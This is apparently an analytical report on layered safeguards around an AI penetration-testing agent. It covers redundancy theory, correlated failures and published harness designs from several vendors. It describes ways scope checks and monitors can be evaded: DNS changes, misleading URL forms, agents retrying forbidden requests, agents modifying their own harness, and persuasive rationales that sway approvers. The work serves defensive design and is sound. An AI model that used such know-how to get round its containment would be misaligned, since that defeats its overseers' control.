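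*Dual authorization*, which requires two people to approve an action, involves the same trade-off. Suppose each approver approves 10 percent of the bad requests they see and is absent 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The firm can appoint two approvers and require both to approve, or appoint three and require any two.

| Rule | Bad requests approved when everyone is present | Requests stalled by absence |
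|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.1² = 1% | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% |
| Two of three | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% |

Requiring two approvals out of three lets through nearly three times as many bad requests as requiring two out of two, because there are three pairs of people who could make the same mistake, but it stalls far fewer requests. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) notes that a designer can raise the required majority to keep compromised voters from winning, or lower it so that the group can reach a decision. Two of two seems right for widening the scope of a test, since a delay does little harm. Two of three may be better for routine break-ins during a night shift.

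A stop order that any one of three people can give fails only if all three are absent. If their absences are independent, this happens once in 8,000 times, but they won't be independent on a public holiday, when all three may be away for the same reason.

### Why separately built checks fail together

Two checks almost never fail independently, even if different people write them without comparing notes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why. They were interested in uses such as flight control, where several teams write a program to the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs.

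Their model starts with all the programs that teams might write for the job. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so θ measures how hard the input is. If someone picks two programs at random and runs both on a known input *x*, they fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs,

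P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the product rule's estimate, and the second is its error. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are always tossed under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time. Yet both land tails 26 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if they were independent, even though neither coin influences the other.

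In the web-shop test the effect could be much larger. Suppose nine out-of-scope requests in ten go to plainly foreign servers, and an address check misses 5 percent of those. The tenth goes to a lookalike, a server that carries the shop's name but belongs to a supplier, and an address check misses 55 percent of those. Each check misses 10 percent overall, as before. Two address checks by separate teams let 3.25 percent of requests past both, and four let 0.92 percent past all of them. The result for four is close to the beta-factor result, even though the checks share no file, machine or author, because they all have difficulty with lookalikes.

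When one program fails on an input, the input was probably a hard one, which makes a second program more likely to fail on it too (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). In the paper's invented example, a single program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37 percent. The second program helps, but far less than it would if the failures were independent, in which case both would fail on about 0.003 percent of inputs.

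The error matters most to designers who want very high reliability. Eckhardt and Lee took programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 and asked how many a majority-voting system would need to keep its failure rate below one in a billion. The answer is five under the product rule and seventeen under their model, which uses an assumed spread of difficulty. They had no data on how difficulty varies, but a year later a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supported their prediction that separately written programs fail together.

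Majority voting also becomes less reliable as voters are added if more than half of all possible programs fail on the input. Suppose a forged letter from the client would fool 60 percent of reviewers. A single reviewer would approve the request 60 percent of the time, a majority of three 65 percent, and a majority of five 68 percent. If approval required all three reviewers to agree, the request would pass only 22 percent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee found cases in which the failure rate falls with the first few extra versions and then rises, so that seven versions do better than twenty-one.

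### Choosing layers that differ

If hard cases cause the trouble, a designer can look for a second check that finds different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance of a joint failure becomes

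P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. When it is negative, both programs fail together less often than the product rule predicts. Two programs built by the same method cannot achieve this on average.

An ownership lookup could be method B in the web-shop test. It uses a public register to find who owns a server. Suppose it misses only 1 percent of the lookalikes, because it ignores the server's name, and 11 percent of the plainly foreign servers, because some register entries are missing. Its overall miss rate is then 10 percent, the same as the address check's.

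| Kind of out-of-scope request | Share of requests | Address check misses | Ownership lookup misses | Two address checks both miss | One of each both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly foreign server | 90% | 5% | 11% | 0.25% | 0.55% |
| Lookalike | 10% | 55% | 1% | 30.25% | 0.55% |
| All requests | 100% | 10% | 10% | 3.25% | 0.55% |

The mixed pair misses about a sixth as many requests as the matching pair, even though all the checks are equally good on their own.

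Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three degrees of effort. With *separation*, designers keep the teams and machines apart and hope that their mistakes differ. With *forced diversity*, they require different methods. With *tailored diversity*, they work out which threats are most likely to get past one layer and choose the next layer to be strong against those. The ownership lookup is an example of tailored diversity. Most organizations that claim independent layers have probably achieved separation at best, for instance by buying a firewall and a scanner from different companies.

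Littlewood and colleagues warn that two programs built with the same method, A, can be more reliable together than one built with A and one built with a very different method, if the other method is much less reliable. But two programs built with different methods, each worse than A, can also beat a pair of A programs if their failures overlap little enough. Ranking products by their individual scores and buying the top two is therefore a poor way to choose a pair. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, where a mix of methods can do worse than three programs built with the same one.

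Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Airbus used separately written software in its A320 family of airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. A security firm faces the same problem. If the person who writes the firewall rules isn't allowed to talk to the person who negotiated the scope, they will make separate mistakes in the code but may well both misread the same clause of the contract.

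### An attacker goes looking for the hard cases

So far the requests have arrived by chance, as when an honest tester's browser follows a redirect. Probability is still the right tool when an adversary acts deliberately, though the probabilities will be different. Some security engineers object that such arithmetic is useless against deliberate attacks, but Littlewood and Strigini reply that the owner still doesn't know when the next attack will come or what form it will take.

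The internet's 13 root name servers are an example. They sit at the top of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, and the system is meant to keep working as long as one of them does. A flood at one site doesn't affect the others, so accidents will hardly ever disable all 13. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, the attack takes 13 times as much work. If all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who finds it once can attack the other 12 with almost no extra effort. And if corrupting one server can subvert the rest, having 13 makes the attacker's job easier.

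A defender's average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who can choose the kind of request will succeed. The matching pair of address checks misses 3.25 percent of requests that arrive by chance, but an attacker who has noticed the lookalikes will send only those, and more than 30 percent will get through. The mixed pair misses 0.55 percent of each kind, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. The two rates are equal only because of the numbers used above, but equal rates are a good target. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detection by category of attack because attackers control the mix, and they complain that most evaluations report only an average.

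Within any category, two layers together cannot miss more than the better one misses alone, whatever the covariance between them. For lookalikes, the address check and the ownership lookup together cannot miss more than 1 percent, even if their failures are completely dependent. A designer who has a strong layer against each category can rely on this bound without claiming that the layers are independent.

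The product rule also leaves out the number of attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 varied attempts succeeds is about 9.5 percent. A human tester rarely tries 1,000 variations of a forbidden request, but an AI agent could do so in an afternoon, without any wish to cause harm, because its task is unfinished. Denied requests can help reveal this persistence, and a gate that suspends the operator after a handful of them limits the number of attempts.

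### What counts as an independent layer

Chemical companies routinely use *layer of protection analysis* to estimate how often an accident will happen despite their safeguards. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out the method in a 2001 book of that name. An analyst picks one scenario, such as an overflowing tank, estimates how often the event that starts it will occur, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each safeguard. The analyst counts only safeguards that qualify as *independent protection layers*.

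A layer must meet three main criteria. It must be effective, meaning that it can prevent the harm by itself if it works as intended. It must be independent of the event that starts the scenario and of every other layer already counted. And it must be auditable, so that someone can confirm by inspection or testing that it still works. In practice, a layer gets no credit unless it also works at least nine times in ten when the plant needs it.

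Suppose the harness and the firewall both read the same configuration file, and each check fails one time in ten for reasons unrelated to the file. In two of the firm's 100 tests a year, someone puts a wrong address in the file. Both checks will then allow traffic to that address, so the firm should expect two attacks on strangers a year unless something else stops them. An analyst who treated the checks as two independent layers would expect only 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, or one in fifty years. The correct number of layers is zero, because the error that starts the scenario also defeats both checks.

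In another scenario, the same two checks are independent. If the file is correct but the harness crashes or the agent gets around it, the firewall still blocks the payment server. Whether two layers are independent depends on the scenario, so it makes no sense to call them independent without naming one.

Sharing a part is sometimes acceptable. Process engineers disagree over whether two safeguards may share a controller. The more permissive engineers allow it if data show that the controller fails much less often than the sensors and valves attached to it. By that reasoning, the harness and the firewall could share a file if the file were wrong only once in 10,000 tests, because their own joint failure rate of one in 100 would be much higher. To reach that standard, the client could sign the file and a second person could compare it with the contract, though some firms will find it easier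 to write a separate list for each safeguard.

A shared file is the obvious dependency to look for, but two checks may also share an administrator's account, an update service, a clock used to determine whether a permission has expired, or a name server that both use to look up which machine an address belongs to. Whoever controls that name server can send both checks to the wrong machine without altering either one.

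### The case that redundancy backfires

The models above make extra layers look disappointing at worst. Three writers on accidents argue that they can do positive harm.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose events follow each other too fast for anyone to intervene. Safety devices add parts and interactions, and they can hide a fault until it is large. The designers of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added a metal plate late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 the plate came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. An ownership lookup could also create a new hazard, because it needs an internet connection and an agent might find that it can send its own traffic through that connection.

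In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied the argument to people, asking whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. He gave three reasons why they may not. The first is that an added component can bring down the whole system, since every new guard has access to the site and could betray it. Suppose that each person at a security firm who can use the emergency override without anyone else has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a year. With ten such people, the chance that at least one misuses it that year is about 1 percent.

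Sagan's second reason is shirking. People who know that someone else will check tend to check less carefully. If a lone reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of bad requests, two reviewers are better than one only if each wrongly approves fewer than about 32 percent, because 0.32² is slightly more than 0.1. Shirking can more than triple the error rate, since a reviewer who approves requests without reading them approves all the bad ones. The 2012 break-in by protesters at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee later became a standard example of layered guards and alarms failing together.

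The third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. Say a firm adds a layer that halves the chance of an unauthorized break-in during each test. If the firm then feels safe enough to run three times as many tests unattended, it should expect 50% more unauthorized break-ins than before. A subtler version occurs when clients describe their scope loosely because they assume the harness will work out what is in scope.

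Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight, makes a different objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which is that many accidents happen without any component failing. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, most probably because its sensors registered a jolt when the legs unfolded, and its software treated the jolt as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The sensors and the software both did what their specifications required, so duplicating either would not have prevented the loss.

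The web-shop test could go wrong in the same way. On Monday the client signs a scope that lists the staging server by its IP address. On Wednesday the shop moves staging to a new machine, and the hosting company reassigns the old address to a dentist. On Thursday the harness confirms that the address is on the list, the firewall allows the connection, and a colleague compares the list with the signed scope and finds no discrepancy. The tester then breaks into the dentist's server. No layer failed, so multiplying the layers' failure rates, as the product rule does, doesn't account for this accident. Leveson's remedy is to ask which conditions must hold for an action to be safe and how the people in charge would learn that one no longer held. In this test, the address must still belong to the shop's server, and somebody has to tell the tester if the server moves.

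### What the defenders reply

Defenders of redundancy accept that these things happen but dispute how often. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping offices can make an organization more reliable than any of its parts, and that removing duplication to save money leaves it with nothing to fall back on. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where several people watch each landing and even a junior sailor can halt it. The carriers' accident record was far better than Perrow's theory would suggest for such crowded, fast-moving work. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no report that a software design fault had caused a catastrophic failure in safety-critical systems that used separately written programs. They considered this only weak evidence, because nobody knows how the same systems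 would have fared with one good program.

Perrow and Sagan draw mostly on case histories, which show that adding safeguards can reduce security but not how often it does. Sagan claims only the possibility in his subtitle, *Why More Nuclear Security Forces May Produce Less Nuclear Security*. To learn how often it happens, an organization would need to compare similar systems with more and fewer layers, and catastrophic failures are too rare for that.

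For operators, Perrow's argument is weaker when a layer can only deny actions and has no credentials or connections of its own. Such a layer cannot authorize anything, so its failures usually cause only delay. The argument applies fully to layers that act, such as an override service or an agent that reviews other agents and has access to their tools. But a denial can do harm halfway through a job. If a new filter blocks the commands that remove the tester's planted program, the client's server is left vulnerable. The firm should therefore test each new layer during stopping and cleanup as well as during attacks.

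Shirking depends partly on how the firm divides the work. Two reviewers who answer the same question can each leave the checking to the other. If one confirms who owns the server and the other confirms that the client wants the break-in today, neither can rely on the other's answer, and they are also less likely to both be wrong about the same request. The firm can replace the 10 percent error rate assumed here with a measured one by occasionally inserting a request that should be rejected and recording who approves it.

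Leveson's objection is harder to meet by adding layers of the same type, because layers that enforce a specification cannot detect that it is out of date. The best candidate is a layer that gets its information from the world instead of the paperwork. In the dentist's case, the client could place a new random code on each of its servers every morning, and the gateway could block any break-in until it had read the code from the target. If the address changed hands, the server there would no longer have the code, and the gateway would block the attack even if nobody had told the tester about the change.

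## Published designs: the layers around a security operator

Standards set out what organizations should do, and design documents describe what engineers have built or plan to build, but neither is evidence that the safeguards work. Most of the designs below come from companies that sell security products or AI tools and are describing their own systems. They still show where engineers put each check and what the checks share.

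### The redirect, layer by layer

Suppose the web shop's tester is an AI agent, and the checkout has just redirected it to the payment supplier's server. The table combines parts of several published designs into eight layers.

| Layer | Who sets it | Who or what enforces it | What it can detect | What should happen if it fails | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written authorization | Client and security firm | People, and later the courts | Systems, methods and dates that the parties thought of | Testers stop and ask | Its mistakes, with every layer that copies from it |
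| Scope check | Firm, from the signed document | A program in the harness | The host and action in each request | Deny | The harness and the address list |
| Task credentials | Client | The client's servers | Which account is logging in | Refuse the login | The client's account system |
| Tool limits | Firm | The harness, before each command | The command and its arguments | Deny | The harness |
| Outbound network control | Firm's network staff | A proxy and firewall on another machine | The destination of all traffic | Make no connection | Often the address list and name server |
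| Approval | Client and firm | A gateway that waits for a named person | Whatever the request displays | Deny after a time limit | The operator's description of the action |
| Log | Someone outside the testing team | A separate storage service | Whatever the other layers report | Halt new actions | The components that report to it |
| Stop command | Client and firm | The gateway and the credential service | Nothing, since a person decides | Let short-lived credentials expire | The gateway |

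Every later layer depends on the written authorization, although it cannot itself block traffic. Its detailed part is the rules of engagement. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines these as the guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a test starts. It makes outside testers responsible for ensuring that someone has granted proper authority and for keeping a signed copy of the plan with all its updates. A footnote adds that testers given a list of addresses should check public registers before they begin, to confirm that every public address on it belongs to the client. This check would catch the payment server if someone had listed it, but not an address that changes hands midweek. The guide is still in use, and a 2025 template for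 US government contracts, part of GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, lists it among the relevant standards.

The harness then compares the redirect's destination with a machine-readable copy of the scope. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) specifies such a check, based on a signed grant, and lists the tricks it must withstand. A host name can point to the shop when the harness checks it and to another machine when the tool connects a moment later. An alias can place a supplier's server under the shop's own name. A web address can begin with the shop's name, followed by an @ sign and the real destination.

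dos Santos ran part of this list against NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that he develops. It rejected altered grants and grants signed with the wrong key, flagged expired ones, and dropped a host outside the grant from the agent's list. But when the main target of the whole test lay outside the grant, the harness carried out reconnaissance on it anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed. All 312 of the program's automated tests had passed, 27 of them on the permission and scope code. The design, as dos Santos (2026) describes it in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, checks every action against the grant before carrying it out, so the fault lay in the program and not in the rule. The harness also runs to 23,370 lines of code, so it is far from the small monitor that Anderson wanted.

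Task credentials limit some kinds of harm, but they don't stop an attacker from exploiting a vulnerability that requires no account. NIST recommends that each tester have a separate administrator account, which the client can monitor and delete when the test ends. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, goes further for AI agents. It describes a proxy that adds the real keys to approved requests on their way out, so a hijacked agent has no keys to reveal.

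Tool limits come next. CrowdStrike's harness intercepts each command before it runs, and a separate component checks the operations and arguments that the agent sends to other tools. Neither is well suited to redirects, because the agent may issue a proper command to open the shop's checkout and be redirected after that command has passed inspection. CrowdStrike also concedes that its command filter matches patterns, which an unusual command could evade, and that neither check backs up the other.

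The outbound network control should therefore stop the redirect, because it handles traffic from every tool. XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems), describes such a control in *Engineering the Impossible*. All of an agent's traffic goes through a proxy, which refuses to look up the address of any domain outside the scope. The proxy also checks destinations against a list of permitted targets, which is necessary because an agent that already knows a server's numerical address needs no lookup. CrowdStrike's proxy looks up each name once and connects only to the address it received, so changing a name's address between the check and the connection has no effect.

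If the agent had instead found a hole in the staging server, the request would have reached a person. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* warns against letting the model decide when it needs human review, because the review is meant to catch the same bad judgment that could lead the model to skip it. The paper recommends that programmers define the triggers in code. At CrowdStrike, the person who receives a request sees the command, its category and a rationale, and can approve it once, approve it for the rest of the run, or refuse. If nobody answers in time, the system denies the request. Approval for the rest of a run is convenient, but it also covers actions the agent hasn't proposed yet, so break-ins should probably need approval each time.

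A log is more trustworthy the less control the operator has over it. NIST's guide suggests building automatic command logging into the testers' standard machine, which leaves the record under the testers' control. CrowdStrike writes its log from a supervising process that the agent cannot modify. Dos Santos points out that someone who controls an entire log can rebuild its chain of digests from the beginning without detection, unless the firm keeps a copy of the latest digest elsewhere, such as in a public register. He has designed this safeguard but not yet built it.

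XBOW relies partly on fixed rules that pause a test when the target stops responding, an account locks or a defence begins to block the agent. Such a pause would have helped when the shop crashed during its sale. XBOW stops the agents but leaves the rest of the system running, so staff can still inspect it. These rules respond only to technical signals, so a client who learns that the agent is reading medical records on a healthy server needs a separate command to stop it. CrowdStrike's account includes time limits and paused commands but no such command for clients.

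### Guiding an agent and limiting it

CrowdStrike gives every agent the full policy in its instructions and calls this "an efficiency measure, not a security boundary". An agent that knows the rules wastes fewer attempts on forbidden actions. XBOW also tells its agents to stay in scope but does not rely on them to comply.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* generalizes the distinction by separating behavioral controls, which influence what an agent tries, from infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. Prompts and model training are behavioral controls. So is the harness, because developers increasingly build harnesses from parts that they or the agent can replace, and a program that is easy to modify can't reliably prevent its own modification. NVIDIA also wants warning signals, such as a score for unusual behavior, to reduce an agent's authority but never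 to increase it, so a long record of good conduct would not give the tester access to the payment server.

Microsoft calls the application layer, the software that an organization builds around a model, decisive because it is the only layer the builder fully controls. In Microsoft's design, the orchestrator, a program in that layer that coordinates the agents, enforces human review, whereas NVIDIA treats orchestrators as untrusted.

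Both companies have a point, because different information is available in each place. Network controls can distinguish the shop from the payment supplier, but they may not be able to distinguish a break-in from an ordinary purchase when both are encrypted visits to the same shop. The application has data on which tool the agent is using and for what purpose. It makes sense to keep the coarse limits outside the application, where no agent can change them, and to let the application make finer distinctions within those limits. If the application then misclassifies a break-in as a purchase, the harm is still confined to systems the client owns.

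### What the companies' layers share

CrowdStrike counts seven layers. Four are nested: a segmented network, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that staff can discard), containers that separate programs within it, and a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses each agent can reach. The other three are the check on tool calls, the check on commands, and a set of caps on time, spending and the number of actions. CrowdStrike describes the layers as independent and reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped so far, but it does not give the number of attempts.

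The layers are different kinds of control. A mistake in the command filter would not open the firewall, and the four nested layers apply no matter which tool the agent uses. But they are less separate than the claim suggests, because one supervising process enforces the sandbox, runs a network proxy, adds the credentials and keeps the log. Denied tool calls and the sandbox's decisions go into the same log, although CrowdStrike also says that each mechanism produces an independent record.

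The person who approves exceptions is a larger shared dependency, because they can allow a container to run with weaker protection, widen the sandbox's policy, raise a ceiling and change the command filter's rules. A tired or deceived approver could weaken four of the seven layers in one evening. A firm could reduce this risk by having a different person approve each kind of exception.

CrowdStrike adds that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment, depending on the task and its risks. This may be sensible for a harmless exercise on a sealed network, but it fits poorly with the nuclear engineers' rule against running with a layer missing. CrowdStrike's default policy also blocks nearly all command-line traffic beyond the local machine, which suits a laboratory with practice targets. To test a live web shop, someone would have to add it as an exception, and much would then depend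 on that entry being correct.

XBOW describes six layers: domain rules, a proxy, short-lived agents, a reviewing model, a health monitor and a log. The domain rules and the proxy amount to one safeguard, because the proxy enforces the list of domains in the rules. If a customer enters the payment server as a permitted target, both fail.

The reviewing model, which XBOW calls the Guardian, might still catch the mistake. It checks each action before it happens and doesn't receive the attacking agent's reasons, so a mistaken but persuasive explanation cannot sway it. CrowdStrike's human approvers do receive a rationale, which could mislead them if the agent wrote it. But the wrong entry will mislead the Guardian too if it gets the scope from the customer's list. XBOW claims that the attacking agent cannot convince or bypass the Guardian, which is a strong claim about any language model, and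 offers no measurements to support it.

These two accounts are more detailed than most. Dos Santos examined the published papers or code of four other systems that run or judge automated penetration tests, and found no claim that any of them enforces authorization with a signed grant. He cautions that code he did not review may contain such a check.

### What the official texts require

The most detailed official source is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards for government and other computer systems. NIST requires an organization to identify which duties must be separated between people and to set up access accordingly. The staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. In the web-shop test, whoever edits the address list should not control the log that would reveal the edit. NIST adds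 that violations can span several systems, so an organization has to review them together, since one person may hold two accounts that are harmless separately but together cover both halves of a transaction.

NIST suggests rotating the two approvers in its dual authorization control to make collusion harder, and warns about delay when public safety demands an immediate response. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces this control. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* includes an older version of a related control, which requires two approvals to move or delete audit records. The NIST catalogue also allows an emergency override, under conditions and by roles that the organization defines in advance, with a record of each use.

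NIST leaves much of this text blank for each organization to fill in, including which commands need two approvers and who may use the override. This is reasonable in a catalogue that has to serve hospitals as well as armies, but a security firm could comply by requiring two people to approve a trivial change while letting one person widen a scope. Knowing that a firm complies therefore tells you little unless you also know how it filled in the blanks.

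NIST defines independence in one place, its guidance on filters that inspect data passing between networks of different sensitivity. It asks for redundant checks with different code, different supporting libraries and separate running processes. This is sound advice for guarding against a flaw in one vendor's software. But under this definition, the web shop's harness and firewall would be independent even if both loaded the same wrong address list.

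European rules for banks put more weight on supervision by people. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial institutions that regulators select to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework sets out how to run one. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the bank's defenders do not. The bank proposes the scope and the authorities validate it. The head of the control team can suspend the attack if it risks causing real damage. Testers need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. If the scope includes an outside technology supplier, the bank has to secure that supplier's participation, which the web shop never did with its payment supplier.

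The European arrangement comes closer to separation of privilege than an ordinary commercial test does, because the testers, the bank and the regulator have different employers and different reasons to object. It is also slow and expensive, and a web shop that needs a test soon will not get a regulator to validate the scope.

Official guidance on AI agents is newer and less detailed. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue to AI systems, with separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI that advises organizations to limit each agent's tools and access and to define when a person must approve an action. In February 2026, NIST announced an initiative on agent standards that prioritizes identity, authorization and security. Maiti (2026) notes in *Caging the Agents* that the initiative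 came without implementation guidance. An organization that wants to use an agent for penetration testing therefore still has to combine general access rules with testing rules that NIST wrote for people.

### The same layers around people and agents

Those older rules assume an operator with something to lose. NIST's guide advises clients to check the skills, experience and integrity of outside testers, and to ask them to accept some of the risk, since they may have to pay for damage they cause. A human tester who reaches the payment supplier's login page knows that going further could end their career or lead to prosecution. That knowledge is a separate safeguard that works even when the firewall is down.

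An AI agent can't be sued, fined or imprisoned, so liability falls on the people and companies that deploy it. They have good reason to build strong limits, but no comparable threat restrains the agent as it acts. Contracts with the client still matter, but they have to require the firm to install and test its safeguards before the agent starts.

Agents are also harder to supervise when they are fast and numerous. In one run against a public practice site, NeuroSploit scheduled 245 specialized agents and finished in 3.55 hours. If each agent had asked for a single approval, a supervisor would have faced about 69 requests an hour. Copies of one model are also likely to misread an ambiguous scope in the same way, whereas someone on a team of five people may well object. CrowdStrike's limits on time, spending and simultaneous activity address the volume, but the company acknowledges that they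 do not distinguish a legitimate busy run from a harmful one.

Agents are easier to limit in another respect. A person blocked by a firewall can go home and use another computer, but an agent acts only through the machines and accounts that run it, so a network control around those machines can in principle cover everything it does. NVIDIA recommends taking full advantage of this for agents that attack systems, by blocking their communications by default and making any access to production systems narrower than an ordinary agent's. People might instead expect these agents to need more freedom than agents that fix systems.

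### When a test turns up something new

On the fourth day, the agent finds a server named "old-shop" that is on nobody's list. This is ordinary in penetration testing, which NIST's guide describes as a loop where access to one machine leads to the discovery of others. Forgotten servers are often the weakest. This server may belong to the shop, a former contractor or a hosting company with hundreds of other customers.

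Published designs start by refusing hosts outside the original scope. NeuroSploit's list of permitted hosts defaults to the original target, so a discovery cannot add to it. XBOW fixes the scope when a test starts, and the agent cannot expand it. A broad entry such as "everything under the shop's domain" would avoid interruptions from refusals, but it would also admit any supplier's server that has an alias under that domain. However, if nobody follows up on a refusal, the client receives a report that omits the machine a real attacker would try first.

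The rules of engagement can specify in advance what happens next. The agent records how it found the server, sends it nothing further and continues with other work, so little time is lost waiting. Someone at the firm looks up the owner in a public register. The client's named contact then confirms or denies ownership, and if another company runs the machine, that company must also agree. The client issues a new grant only after these steps. The tester's belief that the server "obviously" belongs to the shop should play no part in this process, even though it will usually be correct.

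Permission can also be partial. XBOW lets a customer mark a page that the agent may use to log in but must never target, which suits a login service that the shop rents from a supplier. A client could similarly let the agent collect the names of unknown servers from public records but not connect to them.

### An auditor with access to every machine

Defensive work can require wider access than an attack does. Maiti describes nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company and a separate security audit agent, called Tony, that monitors them. Tony can log in remotely to all nine agents' machines to look for exposed passwords and keys, check who can read sensitive files and compare security settings across the machines.

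In its first audit, in March 2026, Tony found four problems that Maiti rates as high severity. One machine had 12 credentials in a start-up file, another had a cloud access key in a similar file, and two had configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Tony fixed all four the same day. It backed up the start-up files before removing the keys, so somebody also had to protect or delete the backups. Several medium-severity findings remained open. Maiti, an executive at the healthcare company Commure, is reporting on his own deployment and gives no independent measure of what Tony missed.

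An attacker who takes over Tony gains a way into every machine, which makes the auditor the most valuable target in the fleet. Maiti calls this the audit agent paradox. He limits Tony in three ways. Its service account can only manage the fleet, only its own account can read its stored credentials, and its actions go to a Google Cloud log that it cannot change or delete.

The log is the best of these limits because it does not depend on Tony's cooperation. But a Google Cloud log of this type records changes made through the cloud's own controls. It does not record each command a user types inside a machine, where Tony does most of its work. The company would need a second record of those commands, which each machine sends directly to storage outside Tony's reach.

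Maiti suggests separating scanning from repairs and authorizing each independently. A scanner that can read settings but not change them would report an exposed key, and a second system that cannot scan would remove the key after its own check. Someone who took over the scanner could still learn where the weaknesses are and see any exposed keys it found, but could not use its access to alter the machines. Much of the scanning doesn't need an AI agent. An ordinary program can check whether a file is readable by everyone, and text hidden in the file can't change what the program does.

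## Controlled tests of software and AI layers

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that separately built checks will fail on the same inputs, but only experiments can show how often. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers can run a program a million times. There is less evidence about AI models that check one another, and even less about the layers of safeguards around a penetration tester.

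### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment on 27 programs written to one specification. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs without discussing the specification with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure if a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from a well-tested reference program's.

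Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
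| Total | 1,255 |

Programs written in different states still failed on the same inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all 323. The product rule predicts fewer than one shared failure for this pair in the million inputs.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. In one case, several students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points lie on a line if the angle is either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. The students had found the same parts of the problem hard, as they also reported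 in a questionnaire.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of running several versions of a program and voting on their results, criticized the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the student programmers had followed no required development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a program with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited their own UCLA experiment, in which identical faults were rare among six programs written in six languages. Joseph added that a voting system gives a wrong result only when its programs produce similar errors, so different errors on the same input should not count.

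About five years after their first results, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on average seven times in 10,000 runs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment that had published one. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but had never tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen with quite different faults. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, leaving less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's shorter one. They replied to Joseph that a system that produces no usable answer has also failed. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which Kelly took part, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

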